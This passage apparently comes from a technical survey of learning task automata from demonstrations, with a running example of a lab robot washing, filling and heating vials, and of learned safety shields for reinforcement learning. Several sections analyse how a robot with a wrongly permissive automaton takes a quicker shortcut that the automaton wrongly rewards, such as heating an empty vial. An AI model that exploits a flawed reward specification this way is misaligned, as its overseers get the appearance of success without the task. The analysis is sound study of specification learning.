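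With the three vial candidates, *wfh* is certainly acceptable, so the robot doesn't ask about it. The trace *wh* has a 0.5 probability of being acceptable and *fwh* has 0.2, so the robot asks about *wh*. If the teacher accepts it, only the optional-fill rule survives. If the teacher rejects it, the true rule has probability 0.6 and the either-order rule 0.4, and a question about *fwh* decides between them. On these probabilities, the robot needs one question half the time and two otherwise.

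Shah and colleagues compared this method with random robot behaviour and with further demonstrations, using the same total number of executions for each. They ran 200 simulated tasks for each number of questions from one to six. The learner that chose its questions came closest to the true formula, and its lead grew with the number of executions. The learner that received only demonstrations was about as confident as the one that asked questions, but it was right less often. They suspect that identical demonstrations led it to an over-constrained formula, as ten copies of *wfh* would.

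They then had 27 people each teach a robot to set a table with two demonstrations and three questions. None of the robot's later test runs produced a wrong table, even when the most probable formula was not exactly right. That formula was exactly right for 14 of the 21 people who taught the simpler task, and for 2 of the 6 who taught one with optional and forbidden objects.

The learner need not ask many questions. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) takes two candidate formulas and builds an automaton that accepts exactly the traces on which they disagree. Any trace it accepts is a useful question, and the paper's other search method finds a shortest one. Each answer removes at least one group of equivalent candidates, so with $k$ groups the learner needs at most $k-1$ questions. That is two for the vial and 24 for the 25 table-setting formulas,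 if no two of them are equivalent. Questions that split the candidates evenly would reduce the number needed, but no method can guarantee separating 25 candidates with fewer than five yes-or-no answers. A variant uses only traces that the environment can produce, and treats formulas that agree on all of those traces as the same.

A question can cause damage as well as take the teacher's time. Shah and colleagues' robot asks about a behavior by carrying it out, so to ask about *wh* it would heat an empty vial. Showing the teacher a written trace instead avoids the damage but relies on the teacher to imagine the outcome correctly.

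The teacher may also not know the answer. *L\*LM* (2024) puts the questions to a large language model given a description of the task, and warns that the model may make up a label if the description doesn't cover the case. Shah and colleagues' method assumes a teacher who is always right, so one false "acceptable" for *wh* would leave the robot nearly certain of the wrong rule.

A learner can ask for more data without keeping several candidates. Shehab and colleagues' learner can request longer versions of the expert trajectories it has seen, but it then looks for the machine with the fewest states that explains the expert's behaviour. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for faulty recordings by considering every trace that differs from the recorded one in a few places, but it also ends with a single smallest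 formula. Parac and colleagues' agent treats its machine as certain and uses probabilities only to estimate which state of that machine it has reached, because its sensors are unreliable.

### Cost, missing candidates and conflicts

An agent that plans for several candidates must track its state in all of them, and in the worst case the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of candidates. In practice, candidates that fit the same record tend to change state together. The three vial automata have five, six and five states, counting the trap state, but only nine of the 150 combinations can occur. The table-setting agent's 3,025 states and the 256 arrangements of the table still made 774,400 product states. The chance-constrained criterion with $\delta=0.1$ cut that to about a seventh, but led to two more bad runs in 20,000.

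Estimating the probabilities also takes time. Shah and colleagues' sampling program ran for about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with fifty. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) estimates a rule's probability from a model of how the environment responds to actions, which avoids the crude assumption that every clause holds by chance half the time. Done directly, this takes time exponential in the length of an episode, but a compact encoding of the possible episodes reduces it to polynomial time.

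A harder problem is that the true rule may be missing from the candidates. Shah and colleagues' ordering clauses concern only the first time each step happens. The trace *wfwh*, in which the robot rinses out a filled vial and then heats it, therefore satisfies all six clauses of the strict vial formula. More demonstrations cannot correct this, because no candidate rejects the trace. The robot won't ask about it either, since it asks only where candidates disagree. The designer could add a constraint such as "a full vial never goes under the tap", but would have to anticipate the problem.

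*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) searches finite automata in general instead of using fixed templates. Its program guesses labels for undemonstrated traces, choosing labels that make the demonstrations more likely, and then samples automata that fit those labels. The paper reports that the program identified tasks from one or two expert demonstrations. The method needs a planner that can predict how an expert would behave under each proposed task, so the designer has to supply a good model of the environment instead of a good template.

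Candidates can also conflict, meaning that no trace satisfies all of them. They cannot conflict if they all accept every demonstration and the robot can repeat one of the demonstrations. They can conflict when different experts supply the rules, when the learner tolerates violations, or when circumstances change. *Notions of Safety with Uncertainty in Specifications* gives the example of a driver who crosses a solid centre line to pass a stopped vehicle, where obeying every rule would be safe but isn't necessary for safety.

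The criteria then lead to different choices. In one of Shah and colleagues' simulations, three formulas had probabilities of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8, and the agent could satisfy either the first two or the third. It satisfied the first two under maximum coverage and the third under minimum regret. Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage for combining the views of several experts, and minimum regret for rules inferred from demonstrations. A drawback of maximum coverage is that an idea gets more weight if the list contains many variants of it.

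Minimum regret accounts for how probable each rule is, but not for how bad it would be to break it. Suppose the filling valve fails, so the robot can no longer produce *wfh*. In Shah and colleagues' reward machine, an unfinished task scores 0. With the probabilities above, heating the empty vial also scores 0. If the optional-fill rule had a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5, heating the empty vial would score 0.2, and the robot would do it. Raising the penalty for breaking a rule from 1 to more than 1.5 would then make the robot wait.

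## Which wrong guesses the agent discovers by acting

To correct a wrong automaton, an agent needs a trace on which the automaton errs and some signal of the right verdict. A robot that waits beside a broken valve, for example, never finds out whether the vial needed filling. How often an agent gets both the trace and the signal depends on whether the automaton accepts too much or too little, and on whether the agent receives the true reward after every episode or has only demonstrations.

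### Trying the cheapest accepted trace

An agent that plans with its learned automaton follows the accepted trace that it expects to bring reward soonest. An automaton that accepts too much often accepts traces that skip a step, and these are quicker than doing the task properly. The agent therefore tends to follow one of these wrongly accepted traces, and if it observes the true reward, it learns at once that the automaton was wrong.

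Fourteen three-state automata fit the nine-trace vial record, and each rewards *h*, *wh* or both. When the robot acts and relearns as in Xu and colleagues' loop, it soon rules them out.

1. Suppose the solver returns an automaton that rewards *h*. Heating at once is worth 1, and *wfh* is worth 0.81. The robot heats an empty, unwashed vial and gets nothing, so *h* enters the record as a failure.
2. Six three-state automata still fit, and all of them reward *wh*, which is worth 0.9. The robot washes the vial, heats it empty and again gets nothing. (Two of the six also reward heating twice, which is just as quick, so the robot may waste an episode on that too.)
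3. No three-state automaton fits any more, and the solver moves on to four states.

This doesn't yet determine the true rule, because 1,440 four-state automata fit the eleven traces recorded so far. In 360 of them, heating twice earns the reward after two steps. In another 888, some wrong three-event trace is worth as much as *wfh*. *wfh* is the single best plan in only the remaining 192.

The robot can fail in this way at most 32 times. Every consistent automaton accepts *wfh*, so the robot never plans a trace of more than three events. Of the 40 traces that short, one is *wfh* and the original record lists seven as failures. The robot could fail on each of the other 32, but only once. This limit holds however the learner chooses among consistent automata. But with ten kinds of event and a known success of six events, there would be 1,111,111 traces of at most that length, so it matters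 how many automata each failure rules out. Here, the failures of *h* and *wh* ruled out all fourteen of the smallest automata.

The 192 automata that lead to the right plan can still be wrong about longer traces. Some of them ignore a fill that comes before the first wash, so they accept *fwfh*. The robot doesn't discover this error because *wfh* is quicker, which leaves it no reason to try the longer trace. If it fills a dirty vial by accident, it will wash, fill and heat, following the automaton, get nothing, and only then correct the automaton.

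An agent favors short traces that the automaton wrongly rewards only if it uses the automaton's predicted rewards as well as the rewards it receives. In Xu and colleagues' loop, the robot uses the predictions to update the tables for the machine states it is not in. Suppose the machine wrongly rewards heating in its start state. When the robot heats a vial in the middle state, it also updates the start state's table as if heating there had earned a reward of 1. The next time it is in the start state with the same camera view, it is likely to heat at once.

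### An automaton that accepts too little

Now suppose the record contains only one success, *wwfh*, because the technician happened to wash that vial twice. A learner that picks the most specific automaton gets one that accepts only this trace. The robot washes twice, fills, heats and receives the reward its automaton predicted, so its planned episodes never contradict the automaton. The quicker *wfh* would have a value of 0.81 instead of 0.729, so the robot loses a tenth of the attainable value in every episode.

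Only exploration can reveal the error. If the robot has three actions that each produce one event, and it picks a random action with probability $\epsilon = 0.1$, it will produce *wfh* about once in 96 episodes, which is often enough to be practical. It first washes as planned, with probability 0.93, and then fills by chance where the plan has a second wash (1 in 30). After *wf* its automaton predicts no reward for any action, so it chooses at random and heats with probability 1 in 3. Xu and colleagues' proof uses a much lower bound for the trace, 1 in 27,000, because it uses 1 in 30 for every event.

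A robot acting at random is much less likely to discover an event that takes many moves to reach. Suppose the hotplate is ten moves from the filling station, the robot has five choices at each move, and only one route leads there. A robot that moves at random gets there about once in ten million attempts, and it must already have filled the vial by accident. The conservative automaton doesn't guide the robot, because it predicts zero for everything off the plan. An automaton that accepted *wfh* would have guided it to the hotplate.

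A designer can make exploration systematic. If all events take equally long, only a shorter trace can beat the current plan, so a robot with the plan *wwfh* could try the 40 traces of at most three events until one succeeds. A robot with a permissive automaton tries some of these traces anyway. On longer tasks, there are too many traces to try them all. The robot could then test only the traces that the smallest consistent automaton accepts and otherwise rely on the most specific one. Whether these tests are worthwhile depends on the consequences of a failed attempt.

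Sometimes exploration would gain nothing, as with the original record, where the robot already knows *wfh*, the quickest success. Its seven-state prefix tree does no harm until the robot accidentally washes a third time. If the robot then gives up, it never learns that the episode could still have succeeded. The three kinds of label that Parac and colleagues use would help here. A machine that goes to its rejecting state after *www* predicts that the episode has failed, but the environment hasn't ended the episode, so the agent can tell that the machine is wrong without earning a reward.

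### When the robot has only demonstrations

Suppose instead that the robot has seen the technician demonstrate *wfh* and *wwfh*, but nobody gives it a reward when it acts, so it must use its automaton as the source of reward. If the automaton accepts *h*, the robot heats an empty vial and receives a reward of 1 from it. Comparing the predicted reward with the received one can't reveal the error, because both come from the same automaton. The technician's next demonstration won't reveal it either, because the automaton also accepts *wfh*. An automaton that rewards *wh* would go uncorrected in the same way. The robot corrected both mistakes within a few episodes when it received the true reward, but here they last indefinitely.

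Demonstrations do correct the prefix tree, because it rejects the first one with three washes.

| | The agent receives the true reward | The agent has only demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Automaton accepts too much | The agent tries the cheapest wrong trace and fails | No demonstration contradicts the automaton |
| Automaton accepts too little | The error stays hidden unless the agent leaves its plan | A new kind of demonstration contradicts the automaton |

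This explains why researchers who learn automata from rewards can prefer the smallest one, while those who learn from successes prefer the most specific one. Each preference tends to produce errors that can be corrected with the feedback available in its setting.

However, demonstrations can contradict a permissive automaton. If an episode ends as soon as the task is done, every shorter beginning of a demonstration is a trace that was not yet a success. Parac and colleagues take the beginnings of their goal and dead-end traces and give them to the learner as incomplete examples, which helps keep it from generalizing too far. For the vial, the demonstrations *wfh* and *wwfh* also show that the empty trace, *w*, *ww*, *wf* and *wwf* are not successes. That rules out the automaton that accepts everything. But a two-state automaton that waits for the first heating and then accepts still fits,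 and a robot that follows it heats an empty vial.

### What an expert's choices reveal

Gold's theorem concerns a learner that sees only a list of successful traces. A recorded demonstration usually also shows where the expert was and what they did next. Shehab and colleagues (2025) show how a learner can use the expert's choices to tell automaton states apart without any recorded failures.

Their expert knows the true reward machine and follows the best policy for it, with a bonus for varying its actions. It therefore takes every action sometimes, and better actions more often. The learner sees the environment states, the events and the actions, but not the rewards or the machine's states. For each environment state $s$ and history of events $\sigma$, it records the probability $\pi(a\mid s,\sigma)$ that the expert takes action $a$. The central lemma states that, for any two histories $\sigma$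 and $\sigma'$,

$$\text{if } \pi(a\mid s,\sigma)\neq\pi(a\mid s,\sigma') \text{ for some } s \text{ and } a,\ \text{ then } \delta^*(u_I,\sigma)\neq\delta^*(u_I,\sigma').$$

Here $\delta^*(u_I,\sigma)$ is the state the machine reaches from its initial state $u_I$ after $\sigma$. The lemma holds because the expert's choice depends only on the environment state and the machine state, so if the expert chooses differently in the same environment state, the machine state must be different. The converse is false, because an expert can make the same choices in two different machine states.

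Each such pair of histories gives the learner a constraint, and a SAT solver looks for the smallest machine that satisfies them all.

Suppose the technician operates the robot by remote control and the recording shows only the arm's position. From the middle of the bench, the technician moves the arm to the sink at the start, usually to the filling station after *w*, and to the hotplate after *wf*, so these three histories must lead to three different states. All fourteen three-state automata fail this test. In those that reward *h*, *wf* leads to the same state as the start, and in those that reward *wh*, it leads to the same state as *w*.

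If the recording also shows whether the vial is full, the technician is never in the same situation after *w* and after *wf*, so the lemma doesn't separate them. The machine may not need to separate them either, because the reward can depend on what the camera shows. Shehab and colleagues note that their procedure also works with such rewards.

Their method's second step looks for rewards that make the expert's policy the best one, which gives further evidence against permissive automata. If heating at once earned the same reward as finishing the task, the best policy would usually be to heat at once, and the technician doesn't do that. The same argument rules out an equal reward for *fh* or *wh*. So the assumption that the expert is optimal excludes the traces that a robot with a permissive automaton would try first. But if the technician nearly always washes twice out of habit, the assumption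 may also mislead the learner into concluding that a single wash earns less reward.

### How long the histories must be

There are infinitely many histories, so the learner needs to know when it can stop. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of up to

$$|S|\cdot u_{\max}^2$$

events are enough, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the number of machine states. Their proof follows the environment, the true machine and the learned machine at the same time. Together these can be in at most $|S|\cdot u_{\max}^2$ combinations of states, so a longer history must repeat a combination. Cutting out the loop between the two occurrences gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination. Any contradiction between long histories therefore also appears between short ones. With ten environment states and at most four machine states, the limit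 is 160 events.

If the learner has the expert's policy up to this depth, it recovers a machine that is "policy-equivalent" to the true one, meaning that the best policies for the two machines make the same choices after every history, however long. The machines can still differ in ways that don't affect the expert's behaviour.

In the experiments, much shorter histories were enough. In one task, where the limit is 256 events, the expert patrolled four rooms in a fixed order on a 4 by 4 grid. With histories of up to six events, the solver found six solutions, all of them the true machine with its states renamed. When the researchers put a hallway between the rooms, the learner needed histories of up to nine events, because the expert had to cross the hallway to reach the next room.

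A block-stacking task was harder. The robot had to build one arrangement of blocks and then another, without passing through a forbidden arrangement. Success gave a reward of 1 at every later step, while the forbidden arrangement gave 0.2 and then nothing. The expert's actions made no difference after either outcome, so it acted at random in both cases. The learner therefore couldn't tell the two outcomes apart and found a machine with three states, one fewer than the true machine. With four states allowed, more than 1,000 solutions fitted. The same confusion would arise in the vial lab if a technician idled both after finishing a vial and after ruining one. An agent in the same environment loses nothing by using the smaller machine, but a person could not rely on it to learn which outcome was bad.

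### Learning from a finite number of demonstrations

With a finite set of demonstrations, the learner can only estimate how often the expert takes each action. It treats two histories as different only if it is confident that these frequencies differ. Suppose there are three actions and the learner accepts a 5% risk of error. If the expert's choices after the two histories never overlap, the learner needs 11 visits to the same place after each history to tell them apart. If the action frequencies differ by a total of only 0.4, out of a possible 2, it needs 275 visits after each.

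These numbers matter most for learning what happens after a mistake. Suppose the technician fills an unwashed vial once in 100 demonstrations. Collecting 11 such cases takes about 1,100 demonstrations, and until then the learner has little direct evidence of how filling an unwashed vial affects the task.

Shehab and colleagues tested two stacking tasks with 20-step demonstrations and counted the machines that still fitted. The best possible count is two, because the solver counts the same machine twice if its states can swap names.

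| Demonstrations | Solutions, three arrangements in order | Solutions, two arrangements and a forbidden one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 |

For the task with the forbidden arrangement, even a million demonstrations didn't rule out a machine in which passing through that arrangement after the first stage has no effect. The environment could produce a pair of histories that would rule it out, but such a pair may be very rare because the expert acts at random after the forbidden arrangement. This is a serious limitation if we want the robot to learn what to avoid.

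With so many comparisons, the learner also gets some wrong. In a test with a simulated robot arm that touched three targets in order, between 1.4% and 1.9% of the pairs the learner marked as different led to the same state. No machine satisfied all the marked pairs, so Shehab and colleagues looked for the machines that satisfied the most. They found two, the same two they found after removing the false pairs. The arm's million demonstrations therefore didn't determine a single machine either.

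The researchers also applied the method to real, water-deprived mice exploring a maze. From 200 short recordings, the learner found a two-state machine in which a mouse first seeks water and then explores or goes home. This agrees with earlier descriptions of the mice, but the rewards explained little of their detailed behaviour. The distance between the predicted and observed policies was 2.66, compared with 2.97 for a random policy. Real animals, and probably real technicians, don't closely follow the assumed model of an expert.

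### When the sensors make mistakes

An agent that receives the true reward can still misjudge its automaton if it is wrong about which events occurred. Parac and colleagues give the example of an office robot with a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time. Only 2 of the office's 108 squares have coffee, so when the sensor detects coffee, there is only a 65% chance that coffee is there. An agent that relearned after every apparent counterexample would fit its automaton to sensor errors.

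The Prob-IRM method therefore lets evidence build up before relearning the machine. After each episode, it records an error equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the machine gave to the actual outcome (success, failure or neither). It relearns when the average error exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 55% for the actual outcome.

Averaging makes it harder to discover that an automaton accepts too little. If the automaton accepts too much, the agent returns to the same false success episode after episode, and the average rises quickly. If it accepts too little, the contradiction appears only when the agent strays from its plan, which happened once in 96 episodes in the example above. Even if the automaton had given the actual outcome a probability of 1 in 1,000, that one episode would raise the average by only about 0.07.

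The record also becomes one-sided as the agent improves, because the agent mostly repeats a few good routes, and its experience increasingly resembles a set of demonstrations. Prob-IRM gives less weight to rare traces because they may be noise, so it may drop examples that once prevented a wrong machine. To offset this, Parac and colleagues generate extra traces from the agent's current machine. They take each path to an accepting or rejecting state, leave out some of its steps in every possible way, and label each resulting trace by running it through the machine.

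For the true vial rule, the path *wfh* gives seven traces. The machine labels *wfh* a success and *w*, *f*, *h*, *wf*, *wh* and *fh* incomplete. The learner therefore keeps its evidence against accepting *h* and *wh* even if the robot hasn't tried them for a long time. But a machine that wrongly accepts *wh* would generate *wh* as a success, so the generated traces also preserve the machine's errors. Parac and colleagues give them only a quarter of the weight of sampled traces. In a task where the agent had to touch four coloured balls in order, using a sensor that was right 80% of the time, it learned much faster with the generated traces than without them.

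Parac and colleagues also give more weight to whichever of the three outcomes is rare. Without this adjustment, the first machine learned in the coffee task captured only that the robot should avoid the decorations, because an untrained agent breaks decorations far more often than it delivers coffee.

Since Prob-IRM can ignore some examples, a machine that the agent has already rejected can return. Parac and colleagues construct a case in which reaching either A or B completes the task, but the learner penalizes adding a second arrow to the machine more than ignoring the rarer kind of success. The learner then switches back and forth between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B. Each time, the agent discovers that its machine accepts too little, but the replacement does too. The number of traces needed for each switch grows exponentially, so Parac and colleagues consider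 endless switching unlikely in practice.

Some errors remain hidden even if the sensors are perfect and the agent explores everything it can. Parac and colleagues describe an office that the robot can enter only after it has been to the coffee machine. The smallest machine requires only visiting the office, not the coffee machine, and it fits every trace that the environment can produce. Similarly, if a filling valve opened only for washed vials, the smallest automaton would not need to keep track of washing. Parac and colleagues suggest adding impossible traces up to some length as negative examples, but they note that the right length depends on the task. Leaving out the washing step does no harm while that valve is in place, but if the lab replaces it with one that opens for any vial, the robot may fill and heat an unwashed one.

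## Safety on unseen orderings when the automaton rewards and when it forbids

A wrong automaton does little harm as long as the vial robot can try again. If the robot heats an empty vial and gets no reward, the lab loses one episode and perhaps a piece of glass, and the learner gains a counterexample. But suppose heating a dirty or empty vial cracks the hotplate, and the lab has only one. A robot that follows any of the smallest automata for the nine recorded traces heats an empty vial in its first planned episode. The learner still gains a counterexample, but the robot cannot run another episode with a better automaton.

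In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) call any irreparable mistake a catastrophe, whatever its size. They point out that most learning algorithms with proven guarantees essentially try every behaviour, which makes sense only if the agent can recover from everything it tries. Reinforcement learning often avoids this problem by resetting the environment to its starting state after each episode. Xu and colleagues' convergence proof needs such resets, because random exploration must eventually produce every possible trace, including those that break things.

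When failures are irreversible, it matters which unseen orderings the robot will try before anything corrects its automaton. That depends on whether the lab uses the automaton to reward the robot or to forbid actions.

### Rewarding and forbidding

So far, an automaton has accepted a trace to signal success. It can also accept a trace to signal an accident, in which case a shield blocks any action that would complete an accepted trace.

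Suppose that *fh* destroyed the lab's previous hotplate and that the other eight recorded traces did no damage. The most specific automaton for accidents accepts only *fh*. With this automaton as its shield, the robot never repeats that accident, but it may still heat an empty vial (*h* or *wh*) or a rinsed one (*fwh*). The shield blocks each kind of accident only after it has happened once.

The smallest automaton for accidents has two states. Since *f* is harmless and *fh* is not, filling must loop at the start and heating must lead from there to the accident state. Washing can't loop at the start, because *wfh* would then count as an accident, and it can't lead to the accident state, because *w* is harmless. So washing has no arrow, which here means that no accident can follow it. The automaton forbids any heating before the first wash.

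Within three events, the robot can crack the hotplate in six ways: *h*, *wh*, *fh*, *wwh*, *fwh* and *ffh*. The most specific ban blocks one of these, and the smallest ban blocks three.

| Automaton | Acceptance earns a reward | Acceptance means "forbidden" |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest states | Rewards *h*, *wh* or both, so the robot heats an empty vial | Blocks all heating before the first wash, but allows *wh* and *fwh* |
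| Most specific | Rewards only *wfh* and *wwfh*, so the robot keeps to *wfh* | Blocks only *fh*, so *h*, *wh* and *fwh* are all open |
| Accepts everything the record doesn't rule out | Rewards all but the seven recorded failures, so the robot heats at once | Blocks all but the eight harmless traces, so the robot can only repeat what it has done |

The most specific automaton is the safest of the three when it gives rewards and the least safe when it forbids. For forbidding, the safest is the one that accepts as much as the record allows. To be cautious in both cases, a designer should be specific about what the robot may do, which means forbidding broadly.

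Minimizing the number of states avoids this problem. If we count the trap state, swapping an automaton's accepting and rejecting states makes it accept exactly the traces it used to reject without changing its number of states. A learner that minimizes states therefore draws the same boundary between two kinds of trace, whichever kind is labeled accepted. But minimizing states doesn't ensure that the boundary is cautious, as *wh* shows in both columns.

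Acting also reveals the opposite kind of error when the automaton forbids instead of rewards. If the automaton forbids too much, the robot avoids the traces that would reveal the error, so the error can last forever. If it forbids too little, the resulting accident reveals the error, and the automaton can be corrected.

### Learning a shield during training

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) computes a shield from a safety rule and an abstract model of the environment, so the first shields for reinforcement learning did not have to be learned from data. It aims for "minimum interference", meaning the shield restricts the agent as rarely as possible. However, someone has to supply the model, and in many applications none is available.

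Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, learn the model while the agent trains, and compare a shield that generalizes by merging states with one that doesn't. In one of their examples, the agent opens and closes the valve of a 100-litre water tank. The tank must never become empty or full, and the agent must wait at least three steps between changes to the valve. The designer supplies these rules, and the learning algorithm infers how the tank behaves.

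1. The learner records each episode as a sequence of the agent's actions, the environment's responses (such as how much water flowed in) and the resulting observations (such as "safe" or "too high").
2. It builds a prefix tree from these sequences, with the observations on the arrows.
3. It merges states of the tree with a variant of RPNI, a standard state-merging algorithm, to obtain a smaller model.
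4. It combines the model with the safety rules into a game between the agent and the environment. The shield allows an action only if the agent can stay safe afterwards whatever the environment does.
5. The agent continues training under this shield, and the learner regularly rebuilds it from the longer record.

Merging states lets the shield block an action in a state where the agent has never tried it. If the learner merges two states and an action caused an accident in one of them, the shield blocks that action in both.

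Like the merging programs described earlier, standard RPNI needs no positive evidence to merge states. Waga and colleagues say that this often makes safe actions look unsafe early in training. In an extreme case, suppose the vial robot has found that *w*, *f* and *wf* are harmless and that *fh* cracks the hotplate, but has never heated a vial that was both clean and full. Nothing in this record prevents the learner from merging every state into one, in which washing and filling are harmless and heating always causes an accident. The shield then blocks all heating, so the robot can never complete the task or produce the trace *wfh*, which would disprove the model.

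### Requiring evidence for a merge

Waga and colleagues therefore merge two states only if the record contains a sequence of events that starts from both and is longer than a threshold called MinDepth. With a threshold of 1, the learner keeps the start and the washed state apart because the only sequence recorded from both is a single fill. It also keeps the start and the filled state apart because no recorded sequence starts from both. As a result, the learner does not connect the accident after *f* with the situation after *wf*.

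The threshold changes during training. If $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length of an episode and $\bar{L}$ is the average length so far, the learner uses

$$\text{MinDepth}=\min\left(\frac{\lceil L_{\max}-\bar{L}\rceil}{\bar{L}},\ 5\right).$$

With a maximum of 100 steps, the threshold is 5 when episodes average 10 steps, 1 when they average 50, and 0 when they average 100. Agents fail quickly early in training, so their episodes are short and the learner requires more evidence. But an agent that finishes its task quickly also has short episodes, and the formula does not distinguish the two cases. Waga and colleagues leave further study of the threshold to future work.

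Waga and colleagues' second change concerns actions the agent has never tried in a given state. The usual construction blocks them because the model contains no arrow that keeps the agent safe. Waga and colleagues add an extra state that counts as safe and send all untried actions there. They argue that blocking an action without evidence against it violates minimum interference and can prevent exploration the agent needs. An action stays blocked if any recorded response to it led to an accident.

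With both changes, the robot may heat a vial after *wf*, so it can learn the task, but it may also heat one after *w*, which cracks the hotplate. The shield is conservative towards an unseen ordering only if a merge connects that ordering with a recorded accident.

Waga and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe if the learned model covers every sequence the system can produce and gives the same observations. RPNI finds such a model once the record contains enough informative sequences, but the shield may prevent the agent from producing some of them. They argue that the learner needs only the sequences the shield allows. If the agent eventually tries every permitted action and episodes are long enough to reach every state, the shield will block all unsafe actions in the limit. This guarantee offers no protection during training, when the model is still incomplete. It also assumes that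 the system is deterministic once the agent's action and the environment's response are fixed.

### What dynamic shielding achieved

Waga and colleagues compared training without a shield, safe padding and dynamic shielding in seven environments. Safe padding, by Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, learns a model that has one state for each observation and never merges states. Waga and colleagues trained 30 controllers with each method in each environment, for between 100,000 and 500,000 steps, and counted the training episodes with undesired behaviour, such as hitting a wall or leaving the road. They then measured the reward that the best controller from each run earned. The table shows averages over the 30 runs.

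| Environment | Undesired episodes: no shield | Safe padding | Dynamic shield | Reward: no shield | Safe padding | Dynamic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1,884 | 1,892 | 177 | 919 | 920 | 922 |
| Grid world | 6,996 | 7,322 | 5,623 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Cliff walk | 1,493 | 1,529 | 478 | −69 | −66 | −66 |
| Taxi | 8,723 | 2,057 | 38 | −148 | −140 | −93 |
| Self-driving car | 6,403 | 6,455 | 5,662 | 28.8 | 28.9 | 29.8 |
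| Sidewalk | 374 | 428 | 273 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Car racing | 180 | 141 | 42 | 376 | 509 | 622 |

Dynamic shielding had the fewest undesired episodes in every environment. Compared with training without a shield, it reduced them by amounts ranging from 12% for the self-driving car to more than 99% for the taxi. Results varied widely between runs, especially on the sidewalk, where the difference from no shield is only about 1.1 times its standard error and could easily be due to chance.

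In the grid world, a robot had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a second robot that moved at random. With the dynamic shield, the reward fell from 0.37 to 0.07 and the share of safe test episodes fell from 80% to 73%. The sidewalk reward fell from 0.93 to 0.67. Each loss in reward is about twice its standard error. Waga and colleagues think the shield generalized from undesired actions to useful ones and blocked both. They consider the losses acceptable given the reduction in undesired behaviour. For the grid world this is hard to accept, since the shield prevented only a fifth of the undesired episodes and the final controller was less safe.

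The comparison with safe padding doesn't isolate the effect of merging, because safe padding also counts a state as safe only if the agent would remain safe after every action. Waga and colleagues note that it often finds no safe action, in which case the agent explores as if it had no shield. This may explain why the first two columns are almost equal for the water tank, the cliff walk and the self-driving car. A better test would run the same shield with and without merging, or with several values of MinDepth, but Waga and colleagues report neither. They also give no results for the original greedy merging, so the experiments don't measure how much the evidence requirement helps.

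Computing the shield took extra time, up to about two and a half hours for the self-driving car.

The best result still had 38 undesired episodes, and a lab with one hotplate can tolerate at most one. A learned shield of this kind reduces repeated accidents in settings where some accidents are tolerable.

### Untried actions during and after training

*Automata Learning meets Shielding*, by Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), addresses environments that respond randomly. The learner merges two states of the prefix tree if their recorded futures don't differ significantly, and estimates how likely each action is to lead to an accident within the next few steps. The shield compares each action with the safest one available. In the experiments, it allowed an action if its probability of avoiding a pit for two steps was at least 95% of the safest action's, so if the safest action had a probability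 of 0.9, the shield allowed any action with at least 0.855.

During training, the model treats an untried action as having no effect on the agent's safety, because a stricter shield would prohibit exploration. The final shield, which stays in place after training, treats every untried action as a violation. A vial robot trained this way could try *wh* in the training lab, but the final shield would block any unfamiliar ordering in the real lab. This works if accidents do little harm during training but serious harm afterwards, and if training covers the orderings that the robot will need.

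The researchers tested the training method on 24 grid worlds with slippery tiles, three designs in eight sizes each, and repeated every experiment 30 times. In two of the designs, shielding made hardly any difference in the three smallest worlds but helped in the larger ones, where an unshielded agent often fell into a pit before it found the goal. In the third design, it made hardly any difference at any size. In one of the larger worlds where it helped, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, while unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the two largest worlds of that design, unshielded agents didn't reach the goal consistently even after 30,000 episodes.

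Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) examine this choice in more detail in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner is given the states that can follow each action but not their probabilities, so it keeps a lower and an upper estimate of each probability. If the estimates of an action's chance of leading to an accident are 10% and 30%, and the designer tolerates 20%, a robust shield uses the upper estimate and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower one and allows it.

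A robust shield can't distinguish an action the agent knows to be dangerous from one it knows little about. Brorholt and colleagues found that it could keep the agent out of large parts of the environment that were safe. Robust shields also did not always produce safer policies. In an aircraft simulation, the agent first found an imperfect route, which looked safer than the alternatives only because the agent had explored it more. The shield kept the agent on that route even though a safer one may have existed.

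Their remedy is to let exploration ignore the shield. At each step, the agent has a 5% chance of taking a random action, which may be a blocked one. When the researchers limited these random actions to permitted ones, the agent eventually stopped exploring, and in two of the five environments it missed better routes.

This isn't an option for the robot with one hotplate. On the plan *wfh*, the hotplate cracks if the robot randomly heats at either of the first two steps. With three equally likely actions, that happens about once in 30 episodes.

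The shields still helped a lot where some accidents were tolerable. In a simulated flight near a gravity well, averaged over 100 runs, the policy learned without a shield crashed in 99.2% of episodes. The default robust shield cut crashes to about 4% but also cut the reward from 30.4 to 8.3. A shield computed from the true probabilities allowed a reward of 19.9 with 4.5% crashes, so much of the lost reward came from the robust shield's incomplete information rather than from caution the task required.

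An agent can also commit itself to an accident long before the accident happens. In another of these environments, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, then follows it for 100 steps. With a lookahead of at most 75 steps, the shield let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. No episodes were unsafe with a lookahead of at least 100 steps.

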